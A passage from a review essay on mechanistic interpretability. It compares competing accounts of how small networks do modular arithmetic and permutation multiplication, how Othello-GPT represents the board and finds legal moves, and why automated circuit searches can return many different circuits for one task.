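| 40 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 56 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the weakness by cutting a constant-attention network down to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and the errors depended on the difference between the inputs. With three circles it was 91 per cent accurate. For each circle alone, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each input's vector, because the Pizza treats the two inputs symmetrically and the Clock generally doesn't. On a scale where 1 is perfect symmetry, the network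 with constant attention scored 0.99 and one with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

They then trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the learned algorithm changed quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, this change happened closer to ordinary attention.

The main plots of this switch leave out most of the networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed a test for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. The test is strict, since a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction could fail it, so some of the excluded networks may well use circles too. But the evidence that the two named procedures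 fit comes only from the networks that passed. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a "robust empirical regularity" and includes Zhong and colleagues' paper among its evidence.

### Inside the MLP

Both accounts described what enters the MLP and what leaves it, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, examined this step in 151 networks with constant attention. They found that each neuron has a preferred angle, and that its output points at twice that angle. Write φ for the neuron's angle and s for half the angle of the sum, w(a + b)/2. Apart from the Pizza's distance factor, the neuron contributes an amount proportional to

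ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If there were a neuron for every possible angle, their total would be an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running over a full turn. The right-hand side is the Clock's score. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so each acts as one thin rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. Studied alone, such a neuron would look like a detector for an arbitrary set of input pairs. The regularity appears only when one lines up all the neurons by angle.

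In the main network, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent. The team also proved limits on the error without running the network on every input, but these were much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent. They take the gap as a sign that they don't fully understand how the neurons divide up the curve. The description fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output.

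The same study found that the network's complete outputs fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86, although constant attention was supposed to produce a Pizza. The explanation is a weaker second wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

When the inputs are nearly opposite, the first part is close to +1, so the term supports the right answer where the Pizza can barely distinguish it from wrong ones. When the inputs are equal, the first part is −1, so the term lowers a score that was already high. The combined score therefore varies less with the difference between the inputs, which makes it more like the Clock's.

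Zhong and colleagues had found the same term, which they called an accompanying pizza, but considered it unimportant in the finished network because removing it lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. They fitted their formulas to networks cut down to one circle at a time, which separates the main wave from its correction. A researcher who looked only at the complete outputs might therefore report a Clock, while one who isolated each circle would report a Pizza.

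### One procedure or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

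A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but the circles serve a similar purpose. On the frequency-14 circle, numbers 8 apart are neighbours, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle. The four numbers closest to 13 are 5, 21, 29 and 110. On the frequency-35 circle, neighbours are 42 apart, and the four closest to 13 are 42, 55, 84 and 97. Only 13 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset, an exact coset here being a set of numbers with the same remainder. Real neurons respond to much larger groups, and more strongly to some members than others, so the network adds up scores instead of comparing lists.

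They also prove that a few circles are enough. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that six frequencies, chosen at random and weighted equally, give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every other candidate by more than a tenth of its own score. A modulus ten times larger needs only about two more frequencies. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which used nearly every available frequency.

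The team had first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had factors. With a modulus of 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide it, but they often learned only one of these, along with others that don't. The neurons for both kinds looked alike, so the team loosened the definition of a coset to cover them all. The general description and the detailed one can both be right, as with Euclid's method, but the general one fits more networks and predicts less about each. For instance, it can't be used to predict whether a network will do poorly on nearly opposite inputs, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ.

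Several of the same researchers later went further, concluding in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a Clock and examined the inputs to its neurons. For a single frequency, these formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than the thin ring the Clock predicts. Across hundreds of other networks, the first layers were also very similar whether attention was constant or ordinary.

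This is good evidence that the two types start the calculation in much the same way, but weaker evidence that they are the same throughout. The supporting theorem assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. No such sum can depend on a + b alone, so the assumption itself rules out a Clock at that layer. The assumption fits most neurons, but the team reports that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a wave in a + b.

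Whether the two types of network look like one group or two depends largely on the measure used. The team compared the types using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.03 for where neurons respond most strongly, but 0.78 for the older symmetry measure, which still separates the types fairly well.

### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

The most direct disagreement is about a different task, multiplying permutations, for which the mathematics had also been worked out in advance. A permutation is a reordering of a fixed set of items, and multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs to multiply.

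To explain more than addition, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks trained on permutations store a matrix for each permutation and multiply these matrices. Mathematicians can represent permutations this way because multiplying the matrices corresponds to multiplying the permutations. The angles in the Clock are the equivalent for modular addition.

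Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They argue that a typical neuron tests whether the product belongs to a particular coset, such as the permutations that put item 5 in first position. The neuron adds a value that depends on the left permutation to one that depends on the right, and the two cancel when the product belongs to the coset. For five items, 25 tests (one for each item in each position) are enough to identify any permutation.

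Much of the original evidence fits both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues found that the logits correlate with a quantity calculated from the matrices. Stander and colleagues proved that a network would show the same correlation if it only counted how many cosets the product and a candidate answer share. The ablations in the original paper also fit both mechanisms. But Stander and colleagues found no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, +1 or −1.

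They then tested predictions specific to cosets on 128 networks trained on five items. If neurons work by cancellation, reversing the sign of one side's values should ruin the network's accuracy, and reversing both should do no harm. Accuracy was 0 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and the networks' already tiny loss fell further. The coset account explains this improvement. A coset neuron signals "not in this coset" with any nonzero value, and ReLU discards half of those signals by setting negative values to zero, while the absolute value keeps them. The matrix account gives no reason to expect the improvement.

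The coset account therefore has better support, mainly because of these interventions. It also relies heavily on existing mathematics, because the team identified each neuron's coset by searching all 156 subgroups (smaller sets of permutations closed under multiplication) for permutations of five items and all 1,455 for six. But they began that search only after plotting a neuron's inputs and noticing that the inputs took just a few distinct values, which the matrix account had not predicted.

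### The wrong waves for multiplication

In modular multiplication, whether a network's method looks messy or clean can depend heavily on the mathematics used to analyze it. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) reported that networks trained on this task use waves of every frequency, which suggested a much messier method than the Clock. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that the method looked messy because the numbers were put in their usual order.

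Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. Nguyen trained a network on multiplication and analysed it twice, once with the numbers in ordinary order and once in order of their exponents. None of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of its activity at a single frequency in ordinary order, but 496 did in order of exponents. In that order, the embeddings also used only four main frequencies.

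Both analyses examined the same network. Nguyen's evidence for the full procedure is less complete than the evidence for the Clock, because it relies on how well the patterns fit and includes no ablations. About 80 per cent of follow-up training runs with other random starting points produced the same mechanism.

### Looking for a solution one already knows

Nguyen could recognise the structure because mathematicians already knew how to turn multiplication into addition. Without that knowledge, the neurons would have looked like 512 unrelated patterns, and a researcher might have concluded that the network had no algorithm. Researchers who already know a solution can use it to choose which quantities to plot and which interventions to try.

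Expecting a known answer can also make researchers stop too early. Chughtai and colleagues had a mathematically elegant procedure that solved the task and matched several observations, but a different procedure matched them too. Furuta and colleagues started from the trigonometric solution, reasoning that their transformer had attention and that other solutions were known only in networks without it. But Zhong and colleagues had already found one of those other solutions, the Pizza algorithm, in a very wide transformer with ordinary attention. A similar expectation would have been wrong for Llama, which answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a twelve-month circle.

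Some researchers now build the known solution into the network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* describes architectures from 2026 that prevent the network from memorising in ways that don't use Fourier waves, in the hope of skipping the long wait before grokking. This may be a sensible way to speed up training, but finding Fourier waves in such a network is weak evidence of what an unrestricted one would learn.

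The best defence of these tasks is that researchers can test explanations far more thoroughly here than in a language model. Zhong and colleagues estimated symmetry from 100 random combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could calculate it for all 205,379. Stander and colleagues could check every product of two permutations and every possible subgroup, and Yip and colleagues could compare their approximation with the exact error. Such tests exposed the gaps in earlier accounts, usually within a year or two.

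Checking every input alone can't show which algorithm a network uses, because a Clock, a Pizza with enough circles and a memorised table all give the right answer to every sum. To tell them apart, researchers had to look at the sizes of the scores, or alter the network and predict how it would fail. Even with every input, a small network and well-developed mathematics, Stander and colleagues called the project "quite challenging" and were surprised by the circuits they found.

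## Othello-GPT: a readable board and hundreds of local rules

Researchers knew the mathematics of modular addition before they examined the network. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, is a harder case because nobody knows how an eight-layer network should carry out the game's simple, exact rules. Researchers have cited Othello-GPT as evidence both that networks build internal models of the world and that they learn bags of heuristics.

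In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A game has at most 60 moves.

### Reading the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

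They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, so the team concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form.

That conclusion depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached up to 99.6 per cent accuracy on the same network, compared with about 75 per cent with the old ones. As with the order of the numbers in modular multiplication, the researchers' first choice of description had hidden a simple structure.

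Both teams also edited the board that the probes read and found that the network uses it. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different colour for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting both missed and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On altered boards that legal play cannot reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, by adding a single vector to each layer.

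The stored board also has a fairly short description. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of the three states of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe with one vector for each square, one for each state and a shared set of weights that combines them. This probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 58 per cent as many parameters as the linear probe, while an ordinary compression of the 192 directions to the same size reached 85 per cent. The paper doesn't claim that the network uses these vectors and weights, and it doesn't study how the network computes the board.

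Li and colleagues' two hardest tests don't show how the model computes either, because a model using a collection of local rules could pass both. A rule about four squares in a line works as well in a new game, or on a board that legal play can't reach, as in a familiar position.

A readable board may also depend on the training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study by Vafa and colleagues in which a version trained on real championship games could predict a move after one sequence of moves and reject it after another, though both sequences led to the same board. That version's board was also harder to read, since Li and colleagues' best probes got 9.4 per cent of its squares wrong.

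### Hundreds of line detectors

The 2024 interim report mentioned in the first section examined how Othello-GPT computes the board from the moves played, and then the legal moves from the board. Its evidence is much stronger for the second step.

The researchers counted 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal. For example, a player can move to an empty A1 if B1 holds an opponent's disc and C1 one of the player's own, or if B1 and C1 both hold opponent's discs and D1 the player's own. The team treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is either on or off and compared it with groups of patterns that all allow the same move. They scored each match over 60,000 positions as

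F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the neuron's activations that occur when one of the patterns is present, and R is the share of pattern-containing positions where the neuron is active. A perfect detector scores 1.

They found 610 neurons with scores above 0.99, much closer matches than those for Llama's arithmetic neurons, where an overlap of 60 per cent was enough for a label. Layers 4 to 6 alone (counting from 0) had such neurons for 75.2 per cent of the patterns, and looser criteria raised this to 90.6 per cent. Coverage may be higher than these figures suggest, because 76 of the 1,036 patterns can't occur. They would allow a move to one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. If the 75.2 per cent is a share of all 1,036, the neurons cover about 81 per cent of the patterns that can occur.

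Removing a pattern neuron had opposite effects in different layers. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the neuron's move by an average of 1.5 per cent and barely affected other moves. In layer 7, the last layer, it raised that probability by an average of 15 per cent. The researchers suggest that the layer 7 neurons even out the network's predictions. Every legal move is equally likely in random games, so its predictions shouldn't favour any of them too strongly.

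Some other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. They could support real heuristics, such as the rule that corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

The main evidence about the first step, from moves to a board, is a single rule. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, a neuron in layer 1 shifts the stored colours of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a note published with the report, suggests as a hypothesis, based on one example, that the network builds its board from many similar rules. The report adds that the stored colours often shift back and forth between layers, as they would if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

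One part of the first step, finding the empty squares, is much simpler. A square is occupied if either player has ever moved there, and Nanda and colleagues found that the first attention layer passes each past move on to later positions. A probe for empty squares was 77 per cent accurate before that layer and 99 per cent accurate after it. So the network seems to find the empty squares with one simple rule, even if it uses many rules to work out the colours.

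### How far single neurons explain the network

The interim report tested neurons only against patterns that its researchers had listed. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the state of every square, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the team replaced well-explained neurons with their trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons made its predictions much worse.

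The method could undercount rule-like neurons, because each tree could check at most four conditions in a row. A line of three trapped discs involves five squares: the empty one, the three discs and the player's own disc at the far end. But a tree can only produce a list of conditions, so any neuron it fits will look like a local rule, even if a more general procedure links many such neurons.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether neurons affect only their own patterns. For each square, they chose a diagonal and a row or column that could make a move there legal, and removed the neurons that responded to one of these two lines. The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points when only that line was present, and by 3.1 points when only the other was. It fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 5.8 per cent of cases when only that line was present, and in 1.5 per cent when only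 the other was. Removing the neurons therefore affected their own patterns more, but the network usually still predicted the move. In some positions, a third line may also have made the move legal, and Singh and colleagues think they are missing other mechanisms.

The best evidence against the single-neuron account comes from *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis project on how the network computes which discs to flip. Maar wrote flipping rules with three parts: the square at the far end of the trapped line, the line's direction and the number of discs in between. One neuron in layer 1 fitted one of these rules well. It appeared to respond when a move trapped a line of discs ending at C2, and it marked D3, next to C2 on that line, as flipped.

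Maar then matched neurons to every rule. For each move, Maar set all the neurons to their averages except those matched to a rule that applied, expecting the remaining neurons to flip the right discs. Keeping these neurons worked no better than keeping none, except in later layers, where many were kept. Maar calls this only mild evidence against the bag of heuristics, because the experiment tested one kind of rule, the matching criterion was loose, and the code may have had a bug.

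The same project found a more general mechanism in attention. Attention heads seem to compute a disc's colour by combining its stored colours from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped it. A simple version of this rule, which Maar calls a rough approximation, predicted 82 per cent of the colours that the probes read from the attention layers' output, and up to 97 per cent in particular layers and positions.

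Another of Maar's experiments suggests that the line detectors mostly don't affect the predictions directly. Just before the last MLP, Maar removed everything that layers 1 to 6 had added to the residual stream, keeping only layer 0's output and the last attention layer's output. The rate of illegal top predictions rose only from 0.007 to 0.061 per cent. The detectors may still affect the predictions indirectly, because the last attention layer can pass on what they compute.

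These findings are compatible with the readable board. The probe studies show what the network represents partway through its computation, while the neuron studies examine how it computes that representation and what it does next. Two networks could store the same board in the same directions but compute it in entirely different ways.

The network also uses more than its internal board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may be using shortcuts, since most squares are full by then and each empty one is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves at this stage, so any shortcuts work alongside it.

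### What a parallel algorithm would look like

In the online discussion of the interim report, one reader objected that any procedure might look like a mass of local rules in a network of this kind. An ordinary program for finding legal moves goes through the squares one at a time and looks along each line. This amounts to a long series of small checks, and their order makes the program recognisable. A transformer does much of its work in parallel, and if it made all the checks at once, that order would be lost.

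The reader's example is a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps, however long they are. Someone adding by hand carries from right to left, one column at a time. The circuit works out all the carries simultaneously. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. A carry enters column i if both numbers have a 1 in some column j further right, and at least one of them has a 1 in every column in between:

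carry(i) = OR over all j < i of [ both(j) AND either(j+1) AND … AND either(i−1) ]

For 0110 + 0011 (6 + 3), both numbers have a 1 in column 1 and one of them has a 1 in column 2, so a carry enters column 3. The answer is 1001, or 9. Adding two eight-digit binary numbers takes 36 of these checks. A researcher who examined them one at a time might report 36 unrelated rules, although a single formula generates them all and the circuit is always right.

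The rule for legal moves has almost the same form. A move to an empty square s is legal if, for some direction d and some number k of trapped discs,

theirs(s + d) AND … AND theirs(s + kd) AND mine(s + (k+1)d)

where s + d is the next square in that direction. Applying this to every square in all eight directions gives 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, which makes exactly 1,036. An exact algorithm with a short description, written out for a parallel network, would therefore be a list of line detectors much like the ones in the interim report. For this step, finding the detectors is no evidence for heuristics over an algorithm.

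The objection is weaker for the step from moves to a board. Which discs a move flips depends on their colours, which depend on earlier flips, so the obvious procedure takes up to 60 steps in sequence. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because each layer can use only what earlier layers computed at earlier positions. Another reader suggested that the network therefore has to work with partly finished boards, and that rules that are probably right are a natural way to do this. Maar's attention mechanism fits this description. Nobody has shown that an exact procedure would fit into eight layers. If none does, the unreliable rules result from the architecture and are weak evidence about whether training favours heuristics.

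### Testing for a short generating rule

The reader who raised the objection also suggested a better test, borrowed from the theory of circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. These circuits could have nothing in common. Theorists call the family uniform if a single program can produce the circuit for any length. By analogy, a network's local rules would amount to an algorithm if a short program could generate all of them.

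For a single network such as Othello-GPT, only the requirement that the program be short rules anything out, so the test becomes a version of the description-length criterion from the first section. A closer analogy would be to train networks on boards of different sizes and check whether one rule predicts the detectors in all of them, which none of the studies above did.

The test also needs a rule that predicts the network's own parts, including which patterns share a neuron, how strongly each neuron affects its move and what goes wrong when that neuron is removed. The one line that generates the 1,036 patterns is not enough, because it describes Othello, and any network that always predicts legal moves has to respect it somehow. One could derive a rule from the neurons for half the board and use it to predict the neurons for the other half. The interim report says that its A4 rule does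 not carry over to other parts of the board. But a parallel network would need a separate copy of the rule for each place, so the test should check whether other neurons implement shifted versions of it.

Maar's experiment came closest to this test because it generated all the flipping rules from three variables. Its failure is evidence only against a short rule implemented by single neurons, since groups of neurons could still implement one together. Lee and colleagues found a short description of the stored board, but not of the rules that compute it. Singh and colleagues fitted a separate tree to each neuron and did not look for a rule that would generate the trees, though their published trees would be a good starting point for that search.

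There are reasons to expect the copies to differ. Training rewards correct predictions and doesn't directly reward similarity between detectors. Each detector also learns from the positions in which its patterns occur, and long trapped lines are presumably rarer than short ones. The interim report suggests that the network, with 25 million parameters, is large enough for the task to learn many separate rules. A smaller network's detectors might have to share rules.

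The network's errors could help show whether it learned its rules separately. If it did, the errors should be concentrated on rare board patterns. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability of illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. They sorted the errors by which rule of the game the move would break, but not by board pattern. The network may also rely on different shortcuts late in the game.

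## Circuit searches that find several circuits for one task

The Othello-GPT studies compared parts of the network with rules that researchers had written down. An automated circuit search starts with the whole network and a set of prompts, rather than written rules, and looks for a small circuit that can still do the task. The search can return different circuits for inputs that the network handles in the same way, which makes the network look like a collection of special cases. It can also merge several mechanisms into one circuit, which makes the network look tidier than it is.

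### How a search works

The search treats the network as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge connects two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads and 12 MLPs, has 32,491 edges. Researchers can't try every combination of edges, so they usually work like this:

1. Write several hundred prompts that represent the task.
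2. Pair each one with a counterfactual prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer.
3. Score each edge by how much the output changes when that edge alone carries its activation from the counterfactual prompt.
4. Keep the edges with the highest scores, ablate the rest and measure faithfulness, often aiming for at least 80 per cent.

ACDC, a method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the last two steps. It works backwards from the output and removes edge e from the current circuit C if

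D(C without e) − D(C) < τ

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full network's predictions and the circuit's, and τ is a threshold. Many small losses can add up to a large one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC on the language model Pythia-1.4b with τ at about 0.0006, and the final circuit's divergence was 0.50.

A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once, then averages each edge's score over the prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this average treats every prompt as an example of the same computation. Suppose one edge scores 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.2 on all of them. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so a cut-off between the two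 would remove the first edge, even though it has a large effect on some prompts.

Even arbitrary choices can change the circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the order in which ACDC checked the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so no order is more correct than another. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges were in all of them. Using zeros instead of counterfactual activations, with the same threshold, raised the average to 2,195 edges. With edge attribution patching, changing only the people's names in the prompts changed the circuit.

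The final test can also make a circuit seem more complete than it is. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this test with a stricter one that keeps only the selected edges. For a small set of edges shared by all their Pythia-1.4b searches, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher on the looser test. A researcher who used the looser test could therefore report a nearly complete explanation that depended mostly on edges outside the circuit.

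### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits imply different mechanisms, using a task that requires only copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model should predict the target. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency bands and a control sample drawn from all four. Three searches for each combination of model and word sample produced 75 circuits.

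The circuits differed between frequency bands. In the four larger models, those for rare words were slightly bigger than those for common words. In Pythia-1.4b, an average of only 27 per cent of a circuit's edges also appeared in the circuits for all the other conditions. A researcher who had only these results might report that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

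But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own, with an average difference of at most 3 percentage points in any model. Repeating a search with new words from the same band also produced a different circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three searches for a band, yet these circuits were equally accurate on one another's test prompts. Much of the apparent specialisation was therefore variation that also occurs between searches on the same band.

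The team also found a common core. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly. This core included heads that attend to the previous token and heads that perform a well-known copying operation, in which they find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

To check that the test could detect a difference, the team built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers in which an opening cue determined whether the model copied from the prompt or answered from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. A circuit for one rule was almost perfect on that rule but chose the right answer only 58 per cent of the time on the other, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

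Their evidence that the bands share one mechanism is good but incomplete. The averages obscure a large asymmetry in Pythia-1.4b, where rare-word circuits were 92 per cent accurate on common words but common-word circuits were only 72 per cent accurate on rare ones. The team attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. They also swapped the model's state at the final position between prompts from different bands, and the model nearly always gave the answer that belonged to the inserted state. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the model stores answers in the same form for rare and common words, but not necessarily that it finds them in the same way.

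### One circuit that combines several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested for the opposite error by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with prompts from each task alone and from both, and kept the top 5 per cent of edges each time. The faithfulness scores were:

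| Prompts used in the search | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit did well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent were only in the entity-binding circuit. The search had therefore combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the faithfulness scores.

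The same could happen within what researchers consider one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. Then they tested pairs of circuits on each other's prompts, counting a failure when the loss of faithfulness exceeded their estimate of noise:

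| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs in which only one did are harder to interpret, because one circuit may include everything the other needs. In one case, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two numbers, but not the other way round.

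Some of the failures may reflect a single mechanism that changes gradually. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between two positions' circuits fell steadily as the positions got further apart, with no sharp break that would suggest a switch between mechanisms. The noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the variation from rerunning the search on new prompts.

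These results conflict less with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues than they first seem to. Continuing a repeated sequence is essentially the copying task from the Pythia study, and here too every circuit transferred. The failures came from other tasks and from larger prompt changes than replacing common words with rare ones. Rai and colleagues count one-way transfer as possible evidence of partly distinct mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues explain it by circuit size. Size can't explain the failures in the same way for Rai and colleagues, who compared circuits with the same share of edges.

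For addition, there was no pair in which both circuits failed. This doesn't settle whether Llama adds with heuristics or with angles, because these searches treat each MLP as a single node, so thousands of separate detectors would look the same as a set of 28 cooperating neurons.

Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before averaging. They record which edges matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns and search for a circuit in each group. This method separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. Of the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, it produced a clear division in four and a weaker one in another, while random grouping produced a division in two of them. For the remaining pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping. When sorting variants of a single task, the team also specified the number of groups, which a researcher would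 not normally know.

### Why there can be many correct circuits

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own.

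Méloux and colleagues also looked for every way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. The same activations can fit different gates. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are, then it computes OR with a cut-off between 0 and 1, and AND with a cut-off between 1 and 2.

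Starting from a proposed algorithm did not remove the ambiguity. XOR has several exact formulas, including

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The team searched the network for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of each formula, and tested the matches by swapping activations between inputs. Every swap had the predicted effect for 159 matches, which included matches for both formulas. Feucht and colleagues used this kind of swap to study addition in Llama, but they also predicted what would happen when they moved a state from one task to another, and no comparable test is available for XOR.

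The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median number of explanations that combine a circuit with an interpretation was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. The number fell when the network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four, so unused capacity is probably part of the cause. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and so few inputs rule out few explanations. All the competing explanations here are exact algorithms, so it is unclear which algorithm the network uses, not whether it uses heuristics.

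Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for different circuits that do the same task. Their method trains a mask that switches edges on or off, rewarding circuits that do the task on their own with few edges and penalising edges that earlier circuits used. For the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John", they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both always ranked the right name higher. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 for random sets of the same sizes.

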